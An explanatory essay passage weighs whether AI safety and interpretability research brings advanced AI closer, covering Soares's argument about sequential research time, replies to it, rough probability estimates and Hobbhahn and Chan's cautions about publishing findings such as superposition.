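He gives a toy example in which aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, for instance 180 researchers working for five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings advanced AI two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too little time to solve the four long problems.

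Soares accepts that real research is more complicated. He thinks studying the behaviour of current models is mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly sequential, so he is more willing to accept side effects from theoretical research. He also expects much more powerful systems to follow soon after the first ones close to human ability, which would leave few years for sequential work on the systems that matter most.

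One reply is that capabilities research may have sequential steps too. If so, a safety project that advances only the parallel part of that research wouldn't bring advanced AI much closer. This reply is weaker if developers can build advanced AI by scaling up current methods, which requires few new ideas.

Others doubt that safety needs a complete theory. Methods that work on today's models might be good enough to align slightly better ones, which could then help align their successors. In that case, researchers need to stay ahead of capabilities at each step, but they may never have to wait 25 years for a single result. Interpretability researchers add that some of their sequential work requires capable models to study, so getting those models earlier could help.

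Another reply is that Soares needs to say how large the effects are. Suppose sequential work will take 25 years, and advanced AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in a 20-year period that includes that deadline. An ordinary project that brings AI forward by 1.8 hours then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the work from being finished in time. Its safety benefit only has to outweigh that chance. But if 100 such projects run every year for a decade and none of the speed-up fades, they bring AI forward by about two and a half months, and the chance rises to about 1 per cent. Soares's argument therefore gives little reason to cancel an ordinary project. It has more force against work that brings AI forward by weeks or months, especially if adding more people later could have produced the same safety benefits.

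### Signs of an unusually large effect

General findings about how neural networks learn are more likely to affect timelines than findings about one model. Hobbhahn and Chan consider it low-risk to publish another example of a known mechanism or a probe that detects a concept inside a model. They are more cautious about findings that might lead developers to change a model's design or training. Such a finding matters most if its benefit grows with training compute, as the Transformer's seems to, and if developers can use it without building anything new.

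A project can also have a large effect if it removes the main obstacle to something people already want. The obstacle might be unreliable agents, a shortage of researchers with a particular skill, or investors' doubts about whether AI can do useful work.

Soares points out that when a mainstream researcher makes a discovery, somebody else will often have the same idea within months or years. A safety researcher working on an unpopular theory is less likely to advance capabilities, and will probably find nothing that developers can use. But if she does find something, others might have taken much longer to find it.

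A record of harmless projects is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless, since a few discoveries account for most of the effect on timelines. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that someone who has safely published five minor results can't conclude that a major one will be safe. They give the example of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Understanding it could make models much easier to interpret, but might also make Transformers ten times cheaper to run or train. A lasting tenfold gain in effective compute would bring transformative AI ten months closer if nobody else would have made the discovery. A project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a discovery would therefore bring transformative AI more than seven hours closer on average, about four times as much as the ordinary project.
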